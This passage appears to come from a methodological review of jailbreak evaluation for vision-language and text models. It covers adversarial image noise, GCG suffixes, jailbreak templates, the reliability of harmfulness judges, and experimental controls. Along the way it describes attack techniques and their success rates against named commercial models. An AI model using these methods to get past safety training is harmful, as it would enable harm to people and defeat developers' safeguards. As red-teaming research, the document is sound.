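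At every step, the search rotates the image by up to 15 degrees, resizes it by up to 20% and places it at a random position on a blank background. It also penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. These constraints rule out noise that depends on exact pixel values, so the search has to find larger shapes. The finished images contain patterns that look like writing. The UltraBreak paper suggests that these patterns transfer because many VLMs learn to read text in pictures.

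An ordinary attack raises the probability of one exact reply, while UltraBreak also rewards replies with a similar meaning. It uses the vectors that the surrogate's language model stores for its tokens, which tend to point in similar directions when tokens have related meanings. The loss is:

L = average over t of [1 − cos(μₜ, eₜ)]

Here μₜ is the average of all token vectors, weighted by how likely the surrogate is to write each token at position t. eₜ is a weighted mixture of the vectors for the target words from that position onwards. Suppose the target is "Sure", with the vector (1, 0), and the surrogate is certain to write "Certainly", with the vector (0.9, 0.4). The cosine is 0.91, so the loss is only 0.09. An ordinary loss would treat the reply as a complete failure, because "Sure" has a probability of zero.

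The developers built one image on Qwen2-VL-7B, using five harmful requests per topic from the SafeBench test set. They tested it on other models with 315 new SafeBench requests and with AdvBench, which they had not used to build the image. They scored the answers with a classifier from HarmBench, a set of tools for testing harmful behaviour.

The attack also includes text that tells the model to begin with a set phrase. To see what the image adds, a reader has to compare the full attack with that text alone. The developers report this comparison for four of the five open models they had not used to build the image:

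| Requests | Model | No attack | Attack text, no image | Attack text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9% | 51.1% | 72.7% |
| SafeBench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.3% | 12.4% | 60.3% |
| SafeBench | LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3% | 92.1% | 88.3% |
| SafeBench | GLM-4.1V-9B | 46.0% | 7.6% | 66.0% |
| AdvBench | Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| AdvBench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
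| AdvBench | LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| AdvBench | GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

The image clearly transferred to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the text alone had no effect. On LLaVA-1.6, the text accounted for nearly all of the effect, and on SafeBench adding the image slightly lowered the success rate. The best control would pair the same text with an ordinary image of the same size, since adding any image can change how often a VLM refuses.

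UltraBreak's success is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' results, because ordinary image attacks also failed to transfer in the same AdvBench test. Across five open models other than the surrogate, the older method of Qi, Henderson and colleagues produced harmful answers 5.6% of the time on average, and a method that optimises an image and a suffix together did so 5.2% of the time. Without an attack, the same models gave harmful answers 6.0% of the time.

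The developers also removed parts of UltraBreak to see which ones mattered. Across the four models in the table, the attack text alone averaged about 26% on AdvBench. Adding an image built with the meaning-based loss but without the restrictions raised the average only to 29.9%. An image with the restrictions and an ordinary loss reached 40.2%, and the full attack reached 57.6%. These results fit Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion that the image needs tighter limits.

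However, the two studies' scores are not directly comparable. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a HarmBench classifier but stopped using it because its decisions often differed from their own. UltraBreak's developers also used StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, from 0 to 1. On AdvBench, the attack raised the average score from 0.02 to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.02 to 0.19 on GLM-4.1V-9B. Some transferred answers were therefore useful and not merely non-refusals, but the average answer was much less harmful than "jailbreak" might suggest.

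### Attacks with a different goal

*Break the Brake, Not the Wheel* tries to overcome the lack of transfer by dropping the target reply. Its attack raises the model's uncertainty at the points where it tends to refuse, and does not require the reply to open with any particular phrase. This could help with transfer, because models may differ in how readily they produce a given phrase.

But making refusals less likely is easier than producing a useful harmful answer. An attack that only does the first could transfer by that standard and still fail by the second, which Schaeffer and colleagues used. A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same models and use the same judge for every answer.

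*LAMP* (2026) comes closer to testing whether noise works on new photographs. It looks for universal noise against models that accept several images at once, and the attack works best with two noise patterns. It reports an average gain in attack success of 19.5% across the models and datasets tested. The tests involve image captions and ordinary questions about pictures, where a successful attack produces a wrong answer, so they do not measure whether the noise can stop a model from refusing a harmful request.

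The same difference explains some of the most impressive transfer results. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* treats attacks on image recognition as a separate line of research from jailbreaks, and places a 2025 attack by Zhaoyi Li and four co-authors in the image-recognition group. The title of their paper gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. An attack can make a model misidentify a picture without getting past a refusal, so a high success rate on image recognition is little evidence about jailbreaks.

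### The unmodified image as a baseline

A transferred image may seem to work because the target model would have answered some of the requests anyway. Zer0-Jack, the patch-by-patch search, shows how much this can affect the results. Chen and colleagues built images on MiniGPT-4 for 168 requests and then tried them on three other models.

| Model | Plain black image | Unmodified image | Transferred image | Gain over unmodified image |
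|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.3% | 40.5% | 51.8% | 11.3 points |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 11.9% | 14.3% | 54.2% | 39.9 points |
| INF-MLLM1 | 19.6% | 26.2% | 54.8% | 28.6 points |

The success rates in the fourth column are similar for all three models, but the attack had a much smaller effect on GPT-4o than on the others. GPT-4o produced harmful answers to about 68 of the 168 requests with the unmodified images and 87 with the transferred ones, a difference of 19. Even replacing the black image with the unmodified one added about 12 harmful answers.

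A gain of 11.3 points is about twice its standard error if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, so chance is unlikely to explain it but could. Schaeffer and colleagues saw rates vary by about 10 points in many open VLMs from random sampling alone. Chen and colleagues could check whether chance explains the gain by repeating each request several times and counting how many requests changed from failure to success and how many from success to failure.

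The attack used a separate image for each request, so it could also transfer where a universal image would fail. The transfer test had no random-noise control, so we can't tell whether LLaVA-1.5 and INF-MLLM1 responded to the particular noise built on MiniGPT-4 or to visible noise in general.

Guan and colleagues measured transfer by how often a model continued a text fragment with toxic content. Interpreting their results requires a separate clean-image baseline for each model, because LLaVA produced toxic continuations far less often than MiniGPT-4 before any attack. Clean-image rates for answering harmful requests cannot serve as that baseline, because answering requests is a different task from continuing text.

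### Why some suffixes work on many requests

GCG suffixes vary widely in how many requests they work on, even when the search used a single request. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) looked for the cause inside Gemma 2, an open text model. Attention is how a language model combines information from earlier tokens as it processes later ones. The study measured how much the suffix dominated attention as the model prepared its reply, an effect it calls hijacking.

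The researchers combined 350 suffixes, ranging from narrow to nearly universal, with 30 harmful instructions. The more requests a suffix worked on, the more strongly it dominated the model's attention, and the most universal suffixes consistently scored very high on this measure.

Successful attacks might have produced high scores because the model was complying, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the model had refused. The more universal suffixes still had higher scores, so compliance alone did not explain the pattern. This strengthens the case that hijacking makes suffixes universal, although a correlation among suffixes does not prove it.

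Testers should measure many suffixes, since a single search may produce an unusually narrow or broad one. As with stopping points, they should choose the broadest suffix using one set of requests and report its result on another.

Gupta and colleagues' tests on VLMs showed that a suffix that works on many requests to one model may still fail on other models. Schaeffer and colleagues contrast their own failures with Zou and co-authors' 2023 report that GCG suffixes transferred to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. They also note that later work disputes how universal such suffixes are.

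### Tests on leading models

The UltraBreak paper also tests its image, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, on five commercial models. The older image attack in the table is by Qi, Henderson and colleagues.

| Model | No attack | Older image attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0% | 22.5% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 12.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
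| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The attack raised success rates by 10 to 14 points on the three small or older models. Its developers left out the most harmful requests for these three, partly to avoid being blocked by the providers, so the rates do not measure how the models would handle those requests.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reports "limited" transfer to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but there is little sign of any. All the rates for these two models are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 requests, so the increase on GPT-5 may come from a single answer. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack lowered the success rate by 10 points. The strange image or the instruction to use a set phrase may have made the model more cautious.

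The developers attribute the weak results to the difference in size between the surrogate and the targets. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and worsened with a larger target. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also differ from the surrogate in architecture and safety training, so the experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed.

Both models date from 2025, so results on them are only indirect evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Research on transfer to frontier models continues, for example in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026). Readers of such work should check whether "success" means a wrong image description or a harmful answer.

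A model that resists transferred noise may still handle other images unsafely. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested six frontier VLMs with pictures whose visible content carried the harmful request, for example in coded symbols. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the coded pictures succeeded 40.9% of the time, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent code written as text. These attacks need no search for noise and no surrogate model, so a tester who tries only adversarial noise could miss a weakness that is easier to exploit.

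## Judging whether an answer is harmful or merely not a refusal

The results of any test depend on which replies count as successes. Some replies are neither refusals nor harmful answers, such as nonsense, an empty promise to help, or a confident answer that is wrong. Common judges score these replies very differently.

### Five replies to one question

Suppose a developer has trained a VLM to refuse questions about train timetables. A tester adds noise to a photograph of a timetable and asks how long the journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. The correct answer is 95 minutes. The table gives five possible replies and the verdict to expect from each kind of judge.

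| Reply | Refusal-phrase matching | Toxicity classifier | Yes-or-no model judge | Graded rubric | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with timetables." | Failure | Failure | Failure | Zero | Failure |
| "Platform the the nine train is is." | Success | Failure | Usually failure | Zero | Failure |
| "Sure, here is how long the journey takes!" | Success | Failure | Depends on its instructions | Zero | Failure |
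| "Sure, the journey takes 75 minutes." | Success | Failure | Success, unless it checks the sum | High | Failure |
| "The journey takes 95 minutes." | Success | Failure | Success | High | Success |

Refusal-phrase matching searches a reply for wording such as "I cannot" and records a success if it finds none. It takes little compute, gives repeatable results, and suits a tester who only wants to know how often a model refuses. Here it counts four successes, although only one reply helps. It can also miss a harmful answer that begins with an apology.

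A toxicity classifier is a model trained to detect hateful, violent or sexual language, so it flags none of these replies. It would also miss dangerous instructions written in a polite, technical style. Using one makes more sense when the text itself is the harm, as in the tests by Qi, Henderson and colleagues that measured toxic continuations.

A yes-or-no model judge takes the request and the reply and classifies whether the tested model complied. Some judges are ordinary chat models given instructions, while others, such as the HarmBench classifier, are trained for the task. A graded rubric gives partial credit for partial help. Only an answer key can distinguish a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one, and testers rarely have one for harmful requests because checking the answers takes expertise.

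### How StrongREJECT scores a reply

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a graded judge because many reported jailbreaks seemed to produce useless answers. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly and colleagues repeated that paper's published example, read the replies in full, and found nothing anyone could act on.

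StrongREJECT gives a judge model the original request, the reply and a rubric. The judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores zero. A reply rated 5 for being specific and 4 for being convincing scores (1 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.875. The rubric also counts a reply with no relevant or specific content as a refusal, so the nonsense and the empty promise in the timetable example score zero.

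The score has no component for correctness. "75 minutes" is as specific as "95 minutes", and a judge model that does not do the calculation may rate it as equally convincing. The study's human labellers had stricter instructions, which required them to look up factual claims and deduct points for errors.

Five people scored each of 1,361 replies from four text models, mostly from 2023, and Souly and colleagues compared the median human score for each reply with the scores from automated judges. In the table, bias is the judge's average score minus the human average, with scores from 0 to 1. Rank correlation is 1 if the judge ranks the jailbreaks in the same order as people do, and −1 if it reverses the order.

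| Judge | Bias | Average size of error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| Yes-or-no prompt about refusal | +0.354 | 0.407 | −0.291 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

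Refusal-phrase matching overstated success and also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from human raters. The moderation tool's average error looks acceptable only because people gave about three quarters of the replies a score of zero. On the other quarter, its average error was 0.761.

This comparison comes from the StrongREJECT paper itself, and the HarmBench classifier did nearly as well as StrongREJECT. The paper tests only language models and says it is unclear whether its benchmark suits multimodal ones.

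### Separating willingness from ability

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks reduce a model's ability to answer as well as its tendency to refuse. A normal jailbreak test cannot separate these effects, because a poor answer may come from partial refusal or from reduced ability. They therefore ran two experiments with 37 jailbreaks.

In the first experiment, they applied the jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, an open model whose developers had trained away its refusals. Dolphin would answer such requests without a jailbreak, so a lower StrongREJECT score after one had to come from reduced ability. In the second experiment, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and sent them to GPT-4o. GPT-4o had no reason to refuse these questions, and its answers could be checked against an answer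 key.

The jailbreaks that most often avoided refusals on three safety-trained models tended to reduce Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's accuracy the most.

Part of this pattern may come from measuring willingness by refusal-phrase matching. This method counts nonsense as a non-refusal, so a jailbreak that merely confused the models would appear to make them more willing and less able. Many of the jailbreaks also encoded the request or restricted the form of the answer, which makes any task harder. Faint image noise may not have the same effect, but neither experiment included images.

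### The jailbreak tax

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much ability models lost on questions they had first been made to refuse. They used harmless questions with known answers and produced the refusals in three ways. The simplest was a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, that banned the topic. The second was fine-tuning on example refusals. The third was rewording school mathematics problems to mention dangerous goods, which triggered the model's existing safety training.

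Strange wording can itself make a problem harder, so the study also included versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the dangerous-sounding versions before any attack.

They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that an attack destroys:

jailbreak tax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

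BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy, and JailUtil is the attacked model's accuracy on the questions it doesn't refuse. Suppose the original model gets 90 of 100 questions right. After refusal training and an attack, it answers 60 and gets 27 right. JailUtil is then 27/60, or 45%, and the jailbreak tax, the share of the original accuracy lost, is (90 − 45) / 90, or 50%.

Excluding refusals keeps the tax separate from the attack's success rate, but it can make the comparison uneven, because the 60 answered questions may be easier or harder than the other 40. A tester can reduce this problem by calculating BaseUtil on the same 60 questions.

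The loss of accuracy varied greatly among the eight attacks. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, which would take it from 93.9% to about 8%. TAP, a related method, also caused a large loss. Fine-tuning the refusals away reduced accuracy only slightly, as did overriding the ban in the system prompt. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, also caused little loss, but it succeeded less than 20% of the time on biology questions.

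Attacks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP each got past the refusal more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by as much as 26%. A large drop does not necessarily mean that the model's reasoning has suffered, because a rewriting attack can also garble the question. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question in TAP and in one version of PAIR, but this does not guarantee that the question stayed intact.

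Larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones when jailbroken in these tests, but newer research from Anthropic suggests that more capable models do lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks, most of them in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Across all models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least.

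The two studies used different attacks. Zhu and colleagues applied fixed templates, with no second model to rewrite the question. They also tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. GCG suffixes caused almost no loss of performance on any of the Claude models. Testers should therefore not assume that a capable model becomes harmless once an attack has stopped it refusing. The loss may still be large on longer tasks. In a preliminary agentic experiment, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by 40% on average.

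Neither study measures real harm. A model that keeps its accuracy on mathematics or multiple-choice questions may still give bad advice when a harmful task requires a long, practical answer. Even a correct answer may add nothing to what an internet search would provide. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, so that they can measure how much accuracy jailbreaking loses on harmful tasks whose results are easy to check, such as some in cybersecurity.

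The same method would work for image noise. A tester could attach the finished image to harmless questions with known answers, some about the picture and some not. If accuracy fell only on questions about the picture, the noise would have damaged the model's ability to interpret the picture but not its general knowledge.

### A changed answer is not a planted answer

Judges that only check whether the reply changed can also overstate an attack's success. *VisInject* tested whether faint noise could make a VLM include a phrase chosen by the attacker, such as a web address, in its answer to a harmless question about a picture. It used a noise budget of 16/255 and compared 6,615 pairs of replies from four small open VLMs. Each pair had one reply to the clean picture and one to the altered picture.

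| What happened to the reply | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording changed, by a text comparison | 66.4% |
| The answer changed substantially, according to a model judge | 46.6% |
| Any trace of the chosen content appeared | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The chosen phrase appeared verbatim or almost verbatim | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

The text comparison recorded a change whenever the two replies were less than 85% similar, so a harmless rewording could count. The overall figure of 66.4% describes none of the models well, because three changed their wording in 98.6% to 100% of pairs and the fourth, BLIP-2, never did in 2,205 pairs. *VisInject* reports a gap of about 90-fold between disturbance and planted content, which fits the text comparison. With the model judge's figure, the gap is about 62-fold.

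Most of the 50 traces were weak. In one case, the target phrase was a request for a card number, and the model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number. A judge has to decide whether that counts. The "human labeller" used to check the judge was another model, Claude Opus 4.7. Their labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But two models can make the same mistakes, so this does not show that people would agree with either.

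The low rate of planted phrases is weak evidence of how often noise can stop refusals, because the questions were harmless and there were no refusals to stop. The attack may also have become weaker when a second network turned a strong adversarial image into faint noise for ordinary photographs. *VisInject* suggests that this step lost the details of the phrase.

### Unreadable text can look like safety

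An attack that puts a harmful request in an image as written text can fail because the VLM cannot read the text. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested 1,000 such requests at 12 font sizes in *Reading Between the Pixels*. As the font size increased from 6 to 20 pixels, the success rate rose from 0.3% to 7.7% on GPT-4o and from 15.0% to 73.8% on Mistral-Large-3. Success levelled off at about 10 to 12 pixels, once the models could read the text reliably.

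Noise that makes text in a picture easier for a vision-language model to read can raise compliance without weakening refusals. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) added noise of up to 32/255 to pictures of small, blurred or rotated text. They used four open models that compare images with text to compute noise that would make each picture match the written request more closely. They then sorted the failures into refusals, replies showing that the vision-language model could not read the text, and others.

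With 6-pixel text, GPT-4o failed to read 35 of 50 requests and refused 10 before the attack. After the attack, it failed to read 10 and refused 28, and only one attack succeeded. The noise had mostly turned reading failures into refusals. A tester would conclude that the noise had made the model safer if they looked only at the refusal rate, and would see almost no effect if they looked only at successes.

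The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were different. With the noise, its empty replies on heavily blurred text fell from 39 to 14 of 50, and the success rate rose from zero to 28%. Much of that gain probably came from the text becoming easier for the model to read. On rotated text, refusals fell from 27 to 19 and empty replies from 13 to 8, while 22% of the attacks succeeded. Balakrishnan and Mendapara take the fall in refusals as evidence that the noise also weakened the model's safety behaviour.

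That conclusion is less certain because the study kept only requests that had succeeded on both GPT-4o and Claude as plain text but failed on both as degraded pictures. The models were already willing to answer these requests in another form, and a refusal may have come from misreading the picture or from chance. Resending the same pictures without added noise would show how many failures become successes anyway. Pictures with random noise would provide a second control.

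Cisco's similarly titled blog post, *Reading Between the Pixels*, goes further and warns that such images could evade filters that extract text from pictures. Balakrishnan and Mendapara did not test the images against detection systems.

Refusal-phrase matching can misclassify a model's failure to read the text in an image. It may count "I can't read the text" as a refusal, and it will count a confident misreading as compliance. The tester can check readability separately by writing a harmless sentence in the same font, applying the same blur or noise, and asking the model to copy it out.

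### How often automated judges are wrong

Precision and recall measure a yes-or-no judge's errors. Precision is the share of the replies it marks as harmful that people also consider harmful. Recall is the share of truly harmful replies that it finds.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
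| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% |

The last three judges are small, general-purpose models given a short instruction. They missed so many harmful replies that attack success rates on the same replies would range from about 3% to 53% across the four judges, compared with about 45% using the human labels. Gao did not tune the instruction, and larger models may do better. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage because the replies came from the dataset built to validate it.

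The HarmBench classifier did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), an audit that collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four open text models. It agreed with people only 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests. The audit's four judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance.

That result does not mean judges are right about only half of all replies, because Schwinn and colleagues labelled only replies that the small trained version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. This filter removed most of the obvious refusals. By the paper's counts, people confirmed about 22% of the harmful verdicts, although the paper appears to swap the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. Some attacks had tried up to 10,000 variations of a request, giving the judge many chances to make a mistake.

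The human labels in this audit measure compliance rather than accuracy. Labellers could count instructions as harmful even if the instructions would not work. The same confident wrong answer can therefore count as a success in this dataset but lose points under the human guidelines for StrongREJECT.

Using several judges did not solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

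### Choosing and checking a judge

1. Decide what the test is meant to show. Refusal-phrase matching, checked by people, may be enough to show that a model refuses less often. A claim that the answers would help someone do harm needs a graded judge and an expert, or an answer key.

2. Record the type of each reply, not only success or failure. The five types in the timetable example are a good start, and a test with text inside images should add "could not read the image". Use the same categories for the clean image, the random-noise control and the attack.

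3. Have at least two people label a sample without knowing which replies came from the attack. *ATTCK-R* (2026) used 300 conversations from eight pairings of attacker and target models. Two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled them separately and discussed their disagreements. They found the line between mild and severe violations too subjective, so the final check used only two categories.

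4. Compare several candidate judges on that sample. In *ATTCK-R*, three model judges had F1 scores of 86%, 66% and 62%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. The best-known model was not the best judge: the open model GPT-OSS-20B beat GPT-4o mini by 20 points.

5. Include replies that the judge marked as harmless, and allow for how many of them there are. Suppose a judge marks 100 of 1,000 replies as harmful. People check 50 of those and confirm 40, so precision is 80%. They also check 50 of the other 900 and find one harmful reply, which suggests about 18 in all. The judge has found about 80 of 98 harmful replies, a recall of 82%. Dividing 40 by 41 would give a misleading 98%.

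6. Calculate precision and recall separately for each model and each attack, and for the clean images. A judge that makes more mistakes on strange text can create a difference between clean and attacked images even if the true rate of harmful answers is the same.

7. Use a different judge for the final result if the search used one to select images or suffixes, since the search may have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend collecting several replies marked as harmful for each request, instead of stopping at the first.

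8. Publish the judge's exact version, its instructions and the human labelling guide. Where the replies are too dangerous to publish, give the number of each type, so that readers can see how many of the "successes" were nonsense, empty promises or wrong answers.

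## Measuring what the jailbreak prompt and repeated tries contribute

Many attackers send the noise or suffix inside a jailbreak prompt, and many count a request as a success if any one of several replies is harmful. Even if every reply is judged correctly, the success rate then reflects the combined effect of the noise or suffix, the prompt, and the repeated tries. To learn what the search for the noise or suffix contributed, a tester has to run the same requests with only the jailbreak prompt, using the same number of tries.

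### Why attackers add a prompt

A jailbreak prompt brings the target word into the provider's list of likely tokens, and it can also bring the model close enough to complying that a small further change to the input is sufficient.

Andriushchenko and colleagues use a standard template with fixed text and two slots, one for the request and one for the suffix. The text sets the opening and layout of the reply, rules out typical refusal wording, and presents the request as hypothetical. They developed it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding rules one at a time and aiming for the highest success rate. A second template gives the model an example of a harmful answer to imitate. They adapted the templates to each model, but not to each request.

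A jailbreak prompt and a search can achieve much more together than their separate effects suggest. Suppose a model complies with a request 1% of the time (odds of 1 to 99), and the prompt and the noise found by the search each multiply those odds by 20. Either one alone raises the compliance rate to about 17% (20 to 99), and both together raise it to about 80% (400 to 99). The noise therefore adds 16 percentage points without the prompt and 63 with it. Both figures are correct, so a report has to state which one it gives.

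### The same search with different templates

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested each template on 50 requests, with and without a search, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Self-transfer means starting from a suffix that worked on an easier request.

| Model | Template | Template alone | With search | With search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Standard | 100% | Not needed | Not needed |
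| GPT-4 Turbo | Standard | 28% | Not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Custom | 72% | Not reported | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | Standard | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | Standard | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | Standard | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| R2D2 | Standard | 8% | Not reported | 12% |
| R2D2 | With an example | 90% | 100% | Not reported |

The final success rates are nearly all 96% or higher, but the search's contribution ranged from 0 to 100 percentage points. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone reached the final rate. That result may overstate the template's effectiveness, because the researchers also used that model to write it. On the two Llama models, the template had a 0% success rate until the researchers added a search.

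The choice of template sometimes mattered more than the search. On GPT-4o, the standard template had a 0% attack success rate, and adding a search made no significant difference. A custom template raised the rate to 72%, and search and self-transfer added the last 28 points. On R2D2, which was trained to resist suffix attacks, changing the template raised the rate from 8% to 90%. The search then added 10 points, or five of the 50 requests.

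Even in a "template alone" result, the attacker may have used log-probabilities to write the template. Andriushchenko and colleagues refined the GPT-4o template by hand, guided by the log-probabilities for one example. An attacker who could see only the model's text output might not have found the same wording.

They also did not run random search on the requests without a template, so their results show what the search adds to a template but not what it can do alone.

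### The jailbreak prompt in Zer0-Jack's test on GPT-4o

Chen and colleagues borrowed a prompt from Andriushchenko and colleagues to make Zer0-Jack's image search easier on GPT-4o. The prompt alone succeeded on 30% of requests, compared with 18% when paired with the original image and 69% when paired with the optimised image.

The optimised image therefore added 51 points over the prompt with an ordinary image, and 39 points over the prompt alone. The second gain is smaller because the ordinary image made the prompt less effective.

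Chen and colleagues used 100 requests from this dataset in their main tests, but do not repeat the number for GPT-4o. If they used 100 here too, and the results are treated as independent samples, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised image and prompt, against prompt alone | 39 points | 26 to 52 |
| Optimised image and prompt, against original image and prompt | 51 points | 39 to 63 |
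| Prompt alone, against original image and prompt | 12 points | 0 to 24 |

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gain from the optimised image, but it could explain the loss from the ordinary picture. With a quarter as many requests, the intervals would be twice as wide, and the one around the 39-point gain would run from about 13 to 65 points.

The test did not include the optimised image without the prompt. Chen and colleagues write that the search would need far more iterations on GPT-4o without a custom prompt, but they give no success rate for that case. Their transfer test used no such prompt, but its results are not a substitute because the requests were different and the breakdown by topic labels the model GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o.

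The GPT-4o test also lacked a random-noise image. Chen and colleagues used one on open models, without a jailbreak prompt. On the 168 requests of MM-SafetyBench-T, replacing the original images with Gaussian noise lowered the success rate from 14.3% to 7.7% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 26.2% to 19.0% on INF-MLLM1. A clean image therefore cannot reliably replace a random-noise control.

A better prompt might also have made the image unnecessary. Andriushchenko and colleagues' custom template reached 72% on GPT-4o without an image, slightly more than the 69% for Zer0-Jack with its borrowed prompt. The two tests used different requests and judging methods, so this does not show that the template was better. But a tester who uses thousands of queries to improve an image should also put some effort into improving the control prompt.

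### Crossing the prompt with the image

The full design has eight conditions. The tester runs every request with and without the jailbreak prompt, and combines each version with no image, a clean image, random noise and optimised noise. The comparisons then separate the possible causes:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Clean image against no image | The effect of adding any picture |
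| Random noise against clean image | The effect of noise in general |
| Optimised noise against random noise | The effect of the search |
| Prompt against no prompt, with the same image | The effect of the prompt |

The tester should use the same photograph in the last three comparisons, give the random noise the same budget and number of tries as the optimised noise, and count only new replies to the chosen images.

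Noise found with the jailbreak prompt may depend on that prompt. Removing the prompt from the finished attack shows whether the noise still works without it, but not whether a different image could. To find that out, the tester has to run another search without the prompt, using the same number of queries. If the target word never appears in the provider's list of probabilities, that search may have no signal to guide it, which is worth reporting.

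With 100 requests and ten replies in each condition, the design takes 8,000 queries. That is more than a small test needs, but far fewer than the 50,000 or more model runs that Guan and colleagues used to build one universal image. To test a suffix attack, the tester can replace the image conditions with no suffix, a random suffix of the same length, and the optimised suffix.

### What a success rate estimates

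These controls make comparisons within one test fairer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains why comparing rates from different papers is harder. It treats a success rate as an estimate of a probability that has meaning only under a stated threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as a success, which population of harmful requests the test represents, and what the attacker is allowed to do. The judge and the chosen requests are imperfect stand-ins for the first two.

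They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must validly measure its quantity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would fail the first condition, however many patients took part.

Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and four co-authors. It reported an 89% success rate on Llama-2-13B-Chat for a method that only changes how the model samples its replies, compared with 31% for GCG, the gradient-based suffix search. But the sampling method had 392 tries per request (eight replies at each of 49 settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising reply for the judge. GCG had one reply from its final suffix.

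If a request has a chance p of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in N tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of 392 independent tries has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The sampling method could therefore score very highly even if each reply were unlikely to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG the same number of tries by testing 392 of the 500 suffixes it produced during optimization.

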